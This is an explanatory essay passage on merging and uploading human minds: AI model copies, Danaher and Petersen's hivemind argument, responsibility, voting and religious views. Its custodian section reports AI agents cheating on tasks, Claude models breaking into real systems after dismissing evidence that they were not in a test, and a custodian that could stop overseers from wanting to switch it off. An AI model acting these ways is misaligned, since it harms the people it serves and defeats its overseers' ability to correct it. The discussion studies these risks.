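### Are copies of one AI already one mind?

Companies run thousands of copies of the same AI model at once. The chips that run one emulation of Ana could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading model. Many copies share hardware, though a company may also spread them over several data centres.

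Copies of an AI can work together more closely than people can. Copies on a team send each other text, and one can give another the complete written record of its work so far. The second copy can then continue almost as though it had done the work itself. A person can't pass on an afternoon of thinking this way. If the copies count as minds at all, those that exchange such records come close to being linked minds. Copies that talk to different customers usually have no contact with each other.

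Copies of an AI model share the same connection strengths, so they have the same general knowledge and similar tendencies, but they don't form a single mind because each has its own conversation and task. One copy can argue for merging while another argues against it. This resembles the shared exocortex described by Sotala and Valpola, who left open how to combine what two trains of thought learn. AI developers usually avoid that problem by keeping the connections fixed while people use the model, so a copy's experience reaches the others only through shared notes or later training. People who merged would need a solution because they would want to go on learning.

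### Who could be trusted with everyone?

Any machine that holds people's minds needs a custodian to divide up computing power, repair faults and keep out attackers. With the access this work requires, the custodian could also pause Ana, copy her, read her memories or change her so that she no longer objected.

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, so it doesn't require minds to merge. A mind made from a million people would not be a singleton if it had a rival it couldn't control. But if everyone lived in one machine, whoever controlled the machine would have the powers of a singleton over them.

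Developers would have to align such a custodian, meaning make it reliably pursue the aims people intend, before anyone moved in. They normally find faults in an AI by using it, watching it fail and correcting it, but that works only while somebody outside can switch it off. People who depended on the custodian to run their minds couldn't safely switch it off, and it could stop them from wanting to.

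People could reduce the danger by giving custody to several independent operators, keeping backups that no single operator could reach, and using simple software under human supervision. But human supervisors would struggle to oversee minds that ran much faster than their own, and defending the machine against AI attackers would probably require AI. Splitting custody among copies of one model would help less than it seems, because the copies would probably share the same flaws.

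Current models are not reliable enough for this job. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If a custodian faced one such situation a year for each of eight billion people and cheated in 0.8 per cent of them, it would cheat 64 million times a year. A custodian would need a far lower rate, even allowing that test scenarios encourage cheating more than ordinary work does and that cheating on a task is much less serious than altering a mind.

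Training can improve behaviour beyond the cases it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but not the results on separate audits. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

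A custodian would have to behave well in a situation that no test could fully reproduce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet by mistake, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A custodian that made the same error could damage people's minds while treating them as part of a test.

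### Uploads first, or AI first?

Some people hope to avoid depending on an untested AI by uploading humans first. An accurate upload would start with human values, and could then think faster, improve itself and help prevent dangerous AI. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the hope that AI with a brain-like structure might be easier to align with human values.

Opponents of this plan argue that trying to carry it out would make things worse:

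1. Some parts of the brain are much easier to understand than others, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of it long before they can emulate a whole person.
2. The parts they understand will include some of what makes brains intelligent.
3. AI developers can use those parts without reproducing the rest of a human mind, including its values.
4. Research on uploading will therefore speed up dangerous AI before it produces an upload that could help.

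Researchers are beginning to understand parts of how brains learn. Januszewski and Jain describe a wiring map from the hindbrain of an elephantnose fish that contributed to the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far. This shows that studying a small piece of a brain can produce useful knowledge, though far less than someone would need to build dangerous AI.

Advocates of uploading could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but they would probably still need partial models to test their methods, and a tool that copies a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. They could leave the brain's learning rules out of the copy, but an upload that couldn't learn could do little to protect anyone. Training a neural network to fill the gaps would make the upload more capable without necessarily making it more human. A single secret project might keep its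 partial results from AI developers, but many people would have to stay silent for many years.

One objection to the opponents' argument is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. If it accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress, and an extra $100 million for brain emulation adds 7 per cent to a year's relevant neuroscience, the money brings AI forward by about 0.2 per cent of a year, or less than a day. The 3 per cent is a guess based on a period when researchers understood very little of the brain, and a project close to emulating a person might contribute much more. Another objection is that mapping the brain's wiring may be less risky than discovering how neurons learn, so people could support the mapping while postponing research on learning.

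It isn't obvious that an upload would be easier to trust than an AI. If its learning rules were slightly wrong, it might not keep the values of the person it came from. Even a perfect upload of Ana would have unusual power in circumstances no human had faced, and improving her mind could change what she cared about. Engineers have also had more practice at inspecting and training AI than at altering emulated brains.

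If the short forecasts for AI are right, partial emulations would arrive too late to speed up AI much, and uploads would arrive too late to protect anyone from it. The dispute matters more if Erdil's later date is closer to correct, or if governments agree to stop developing more powerful AI. Such an agreement would give uploading time to catch up, but it would also have to cover partial emulations, since a laboratory could otherwise use them to build the kind of AI it banned.

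## Would one merged mind be good? The dispute from 2020 to 2026

Even if Ana and Ben can link their minds safely, and the AI that looks after the connection is trustworthy, they still have to decide whether to do it. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), make the most developed case that they might have good reason to. They present a merged society as one of several desirable futures, without claiming that it would be the best.

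Their "society" can be as small as two people. A hivemind in the broad sense is a group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, as close couples and some companies arguably do already. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, have no moral value of their own and can't be recovered from it. Linked minds are a hivemind in the broad sense, and a single merged mind is one in the narrow sense. Groups can also have two kinds of unity. Members with rational unity share beliefs, desires and plans, while members with phenomenological unity see, hear or feel the same thing. A well-run company has some rational unity but almost no phenomenological unity.

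### The argument for keeping an open mind

Danaher and Petersen begin by trying to loosen the reader's attachment to individuals:

1. Moral norms have changed dramatically over time, and they differ between cultures.
2. People should therefore be open to the possibility that their present norms are wrong, and be willing to experiment with others.
3. The Western commitment to the individual is one of these norms.
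4. People should therefore be open to alternatives, including a hivemind.

A white European man of the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture, so his confidence in his own values was misplaced. The philosopher Tim Christie objected that the morality of a hive would be too alien for people to judge. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could merge in small steps, each attractive by today's standards. Parents already text each other about who will collect a sick child. An implant might let someone at a party silently ask her husband to rescue her. Later, a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes.

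The argument supports experimenting, but it counts against one permanent mind for everyone. Opinion about slavery changed partly because some people disagreed with the majority and kept saying so. A single mind that included everybody in 1750 might have rejected slavery sooner, since it would have remembered being enslaved. But if all its members had been wrong about something, nobody outside would have been left to correct it. An experiment also needs a comparison, and merging everyone would leave nothing to compare the result with.

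### Four reasons to want a merger

Danaher and Petersen's first reason for wanting a hivemind is intimacy. People value closeness, yet even lovers can't get past the barrier between their minds. They answer the objection that intimacy requires two people by saying that members of a hivemind could keep some individuality, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy requires people to stop before they merge completely. The first answer is good, but the second is doubtful. If Ana and Ben became a single mind, there would no longer be two people to be close to each other, and a single mind that included everyone would have no one else to be close to.

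A hivemind might also solve problems better. Research is getting harder, and large teams now publish papers that no member fully understands. Curing cancer matters far more than who cures it, so it may not matter if a group gets the credit. This is a reason to improve teamwork, but to justify surgery, linked minds would have to outperform ordinary teams that use AI.

The third reason is that people favour themselves. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep fact of personal identity, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared", and he cared more about others. If Ana and Ben are not separate people, she can't put herself ahead of him. But a merged group could still be selfish towards outsiders, and generosity would mean little to a mind with no outsiders. Danaher and Petersen grant that individualism also produces care, courage and charity.

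Finally, they argue that a hivemind could have a meaningful life. On most secular theories, meaning comes from satisfaction, from doing something worthwhile, or from both, and a group could achieve either. On Robert Nozick's theory, people find meaning by going beyond their own limits and joining something larger, which members of a hivemind would literally do. The hivemind might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders, though this wouldn't help members who wanted to live longer themselves.

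None of these reasons requires everyone to join, and intimacy and generosity both require someone else. The case is therefore strongest for small, voluntary groups of linked minds, and it offers very little support for one mind that includes all of humanity.

### Can people give up being individuals?

Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. The first is that people can't avoid being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that the drives in one body have to settle on one plan because the body can only do one thing at a time. Christie added that humans are biologically separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen point out that both critics accept that technology could change this. They also mention the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time. Strawson is a weak counterexample, because he may feel little connection to his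 past self but presumably still knows that another person's pain isn't his.

The second objection is that communist regimes put the group above the individual, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes wanted equality or an end to capitalism, not a group mind, and that they may have failed because people could not really become one. But the danger remains while a merger is incomplete, because somebody has to say what the group wants, and that person can present their own wishes as everybody's.

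The last objection is that nobody may be able to validly consent to being dissolved, just as nobody can validly consent to being a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible partly because slaves keep their sense of self and lose their freedom, whereas a fully merged person no longer has a separate self to oppress. Like Zohny and Savulescu, they compare merging completely to choosing euthanasia. They also advise people to try moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible.

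In *Pluribus*, a television series by Vince Gilligan that began in November 2025, a virus links nearly everyone on Earth into a contented group mind, though almost nobody agreed to join. The joined are peaceful and kind, and they want to include the dozen or so people who are immune. One of these, a novelist called Carol, wants the old world back, and viewers have argued about whether she is right. The happiness of the joined can't settle this, because the virus also changed what they want. Danaher and Petersen would condemn the forced joining as coercion. A harder case is the immune girl who chooses to join after everyone in her village has. She consents, but by then refusing would mean living without her family.

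### Who is responsible for what a group does?

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) focuses less on whether linked minds would be good than on whether existing ideas about responsibility could apply to them. On a standard account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people act together if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know this. The monkeys who jointly moved a virtual arm met none of these conditions, because none knew that the others existed.

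A human network could work the same way. Suppose an AI combines brain signals from a thousand people and decides to sell a company's shares. None of them might recognise the decision as their own or understand how the AI weighed their signals. A few members may also receive all the information while the rest receive very little.

Suppose Ana and Ben merge, commit a fraud and separate. Lyreskog and colleagues consider several answers to who is responsible. Ana and Ben might be responsible as a group, as two individuals, or because each of them was the one agent who did it, or perhaps nobody is responsible, since the guilty mind no longer exists. The researchers tentatively suggest looking at whether the merger can be undone. A court would have to treat a permanently merged mind as one individual, but if the merger is reversible, it could hold the members accountable for whatever they intended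 or could have foreseen.

The first half of this test has the odd result that if two groups committed identical frauds, members could be prosecuted only in the group with the better surgeon. The second half is more useful but needs an addition. If Ana knew when she joined that nobody could predict what the merged mind would do, that unpredictability alone shouldn't excuse her, just as courts don't excuse drunk drivers for failing to foresee which car they would hit.

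### What connected minds owe each other

Many philosophers think that once two minds are closely enough connected, they stop having duties to each other and become one unit, with duties only to itself. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) rejects this view even for a single ordinary person. He imagines someone's sober "day self" and drinking "night self", who share a body, memories and a life story. He argues that they can still be in the circumstances of justice, in which parties with conflicting aims need fair terms for living together.

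He applied this to joined minds in a 2022 talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, based on work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs. The day self should look for a compromise first and use force, such as locking up the drink, only as a last resort. In the same way, minds that still have some separate beliefs and values owe each other respect, however much they share. If Ana and Ben share all their memories but Ben still wants to play chess on Sundays, the pair may not treat his wish as a craving to suppress.

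The view is more convincing for Ben, who had a life of his own before the link, than for the smoker, since it may seem strange that she could wrong her evening self by throwing away her cigarettes. It also raises a problem for any group that is becoming a single mind. The group has duties to Ben only while he disagrees, so it could end those duties by ending the disagreement. Sebo would forbid it to do this by force. But if Ana's preferences gradually spread to Ben until he no longer cares for chess, it is much harder to say who wronged him, or when.

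Sebo also suggests that if the night self cheats on a partner, the day self may not be to blame but should still apologise, as a new president may have to apologise for what an earlier one did. Likewise, after separating, Ana might owe the fraud's victims compensation for something she would never have done on her own.

### A million people merge

Suppose one million of a country's ten million voters merge. If their minds are only linked, they keep their million votes but lose the secret ballot, because each of them can tell how the others mean to vote and can pressure them beforehand.

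If a million people become a single mind, the country has to choose between two bad voting rules. Under one vote per body, the mind casts a million identical votes. Before the merger, these people might have split 52 to 48, giving one side a lead of 40,000. Now that side leads by a million and can win with only 44.4 per cent of the other nine million votes. Under one vote per mind, the group loses 999,999 votes by merging. If its members can separate, they could regain those votes by separating the day before an election and rejoining the day after. Counting bodies would work even worse for uploads, which could gain votes by ordering more bodies.

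Merging also changes the right to life. When one of a million linked people dies, a person has died, but a single mind with a million bodies would lose only a millionth of its brain tissue. The same fraction of Ana's brain would be 86,000 neurons, about as many as an adult loses every day by one estimate. The mind might therefore give up a body as readily as Ana would risk a bruise. Zohny and Savulescu raise a small version of this problem when they ask whether a merged couple may let one of their two bodies waste away. The law could still protect every body in case the people ever separate, but the mind could reasonably object that this would stop it from doing as it likes with itself.

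Property would also need new rules. If merging counts as dying, Ana's daughter inherits her house. Otherwise, the daughter may have to share her mother, and perhaps her inheritance, with the children of the 999,999 other people who merged.

Welfare is even harder to count. If two minds share one pleasure, Sebo leans towards counting it once, plus whatever further pleasure each takes in having it. Suppose a million people separately enjoy a concert, and each gets ten units of pleasure. The total is ten million. If they all share one experience worth ten units, the total is ten plus their further pleasures, which would have to be nearly ten units each to reach ten million. A single merged mind has no separate members to add further pleasures, so it would have to enjoy the concert a million times as intensely as one person did to match that total. Merging could also reduce pain, since a million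 toothaches could become one. The overall effect on welfare depends almost entirely on whether connecting minds would strengthen or weaken their experiences, and Sebo doesn't know which it would do.

He also thinks parts and wholes can have moral claims at the same time. A million linked people might then have a million and one claims, one for each person and one for the group. If they merged into a single mind, there would be only one claim. Whether anyone loses by the merger depends on whether the million people survive in it.

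### Dissent, failure and ownership

Opponents of a single mind worry about what would happen when it was wrong. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If they are so closely joined that they all make the same mistakes, the group will be right only 55 per cent of the time. A defender could reply that a single mind would have everyone's evidence and could weigh it better than a vote does. That is true if its parts form their judgements before they influence each other, but then they would have to stay partly separate.

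A merged mind would also be a single point of failure. Suppose any mind has a 1 per cent chance each century of going disastrously wrong, through an attack, a fault or a bad idea. Among a hundred separate minds, one will fail per century on average, and the others can help it or learn from it. With only one mind, there is a 1 per cent chance each century that everybody is lost. The average loss is the same in both cases, but if the merged mind fails, nobody is left to repair the damage.

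Torres is more worried about who will have access. Torres thinks the technology's owners will never let the masses join them, because these owners already live behind gates and build bunkers, and that the digital afterlife "is not for the 99.9 percent". Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that offers to preserve brains for later uploading. If Torres is right about both access and the hive mind, only the very rich would merge.

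The first uploads would probably be rich, because scanning a brain would cost a lot. Owners are less likely to exclude everyone else forever, because they could make more money by letting people in and charging them rent. That might be no better for Ana. Once her memories had mixed with other people's, she would have no separate file to move to a cheaper data centre, so the owner could charge whatever it liked.

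### Religious arguments

Two recent Vatican documents address transhumanism. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI published in January 2025, objects that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) focuses mainly on transhumanism and posthumanism. In a news report, *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, Mares (2026) reports the commission's warning that people who trust technology totally may replace the living God with a "virtual God". Agenzia SIR's news report, *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, lists dignity, identity and social justice among the things the commission considers at risk.

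Isabella Piro's summary of the document is titled *Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*. This emphasis suggests an objection to a single mind in particular, because a relationship needs more than one person. The commission wrote the document for the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*, a 1965 text of the Second Vatican Council, which teaches that a human being "cannot fully find himself except through a sincere gift of himself". If Ana gives herself to Ben in this sense, she must still exist afterwards as the person who gave. Teilhard also insisted that union with Omega would keep persons distinct. Christians who argue this way could accept great closeness, perhaps even some linking of minds, as long as it didn't absorb the people.

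A believer in separate souls can also reply that a single mind is impossible. On this view, wires might give Ana and Ben the same memories and wishes, but two souls would still have them. Someone who doesn't already believe in souls has no reason to accept this.

Danaher and Petersen support their case with Abhidharma, a Buddhist tradition that denies there is a lasting self and blames greed, pride and jealousy on people's attachment to one. This shows that a serious moral tradition can do without individualism, but it is not a reason to merge. If the self is an illusion, Ana can stop clinging to it without merging. A merged mind could have the same illusion on a larger scale and be very attached to itself.

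### What the public has said

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips implanted in the brain to let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of these, 56 per cent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent said it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure. Some 78 per cent would not want such a chip themselves. But 59 per cent said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

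These figures predate Neuralink's first implant in a person, as do four studies of uploading published in 2018, with 952 participants in total. In those studies, people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve of a scientist who uploaded his mind, and people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn him. Neither Pew nor the uploading studies measured support for a full merger. People who reject a chip for private use might reject a shared one even more firmly, but Pew's question didn't test this.

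### Conditions both sides might accept

Danaher and Petersen want consent, a chance to withdraw while people are still individuals, and moderate trials first. Many opponents would ask for the same conditions, along with protection for people who refuse. The table compares how far each kind of merger could meet these conditions.

| Condition | Linked minds | Single mind of volunteers | Single mind of everyone |
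|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Members can give it and renew it | Only before joining | Only if every person on Earth agrees |
| A right to leave | Yes, if members can close the link | No separate member is left to use it | No separate member is left, and there is nowhere to go |
| Gradual steps | Yes | Until the last step | Until the last step |
| Protected lives for people who refuse | Yes | Yes, if the mind keeps its word | No, because nobody may stay outside |

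Linked minds could meet all four, though consent would take some care. Ana might write down beforehand which of her values matter most, and ask for the link to close if she starts to lose them. Zohny and Savulescu doubt that this would work, because the changed Ana may no longer want anyone to follow her instructions. A timetable might work better. The link could open for a month, then close for two weeks, and reopen only if Ana and Ben each asked for it while apart. Her values might still have shifted, but Ben couldn't influence her while she decided.

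A single mind can't offer Ana a right to leave, because she would no longer exist within it to ask. The mind itself might decide to divide. Outsiders could insist beforehand on dividing it after a year, but by then the new mind might very much want to live. If Sebo is right that a whole can have moral claims of its own, splitting it against its will could be a serious wrong, even if the split brought back something like Ana and Ben.

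Refusals are another problem for a plan to merge everyone into one mind. If only one person in a thousand refused, eight million people would be left out. The plan's supporters would then have to force them to join or give up on including everyone. A promise to leave them alone may not protect them enough, especially if merged people have a competitive advantage. Those who refuse would need their own land, computers and savings, and enough political power to keep them.

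Children are a hard case for both sides. A baby can't consent to a link, but parents who loved being linked might feel cruel leaving their baby unlinked. They might also want to start early because young brains adapt more easily than adult ones. If they waited until the child was old enough to refuse, the link might not work as well.
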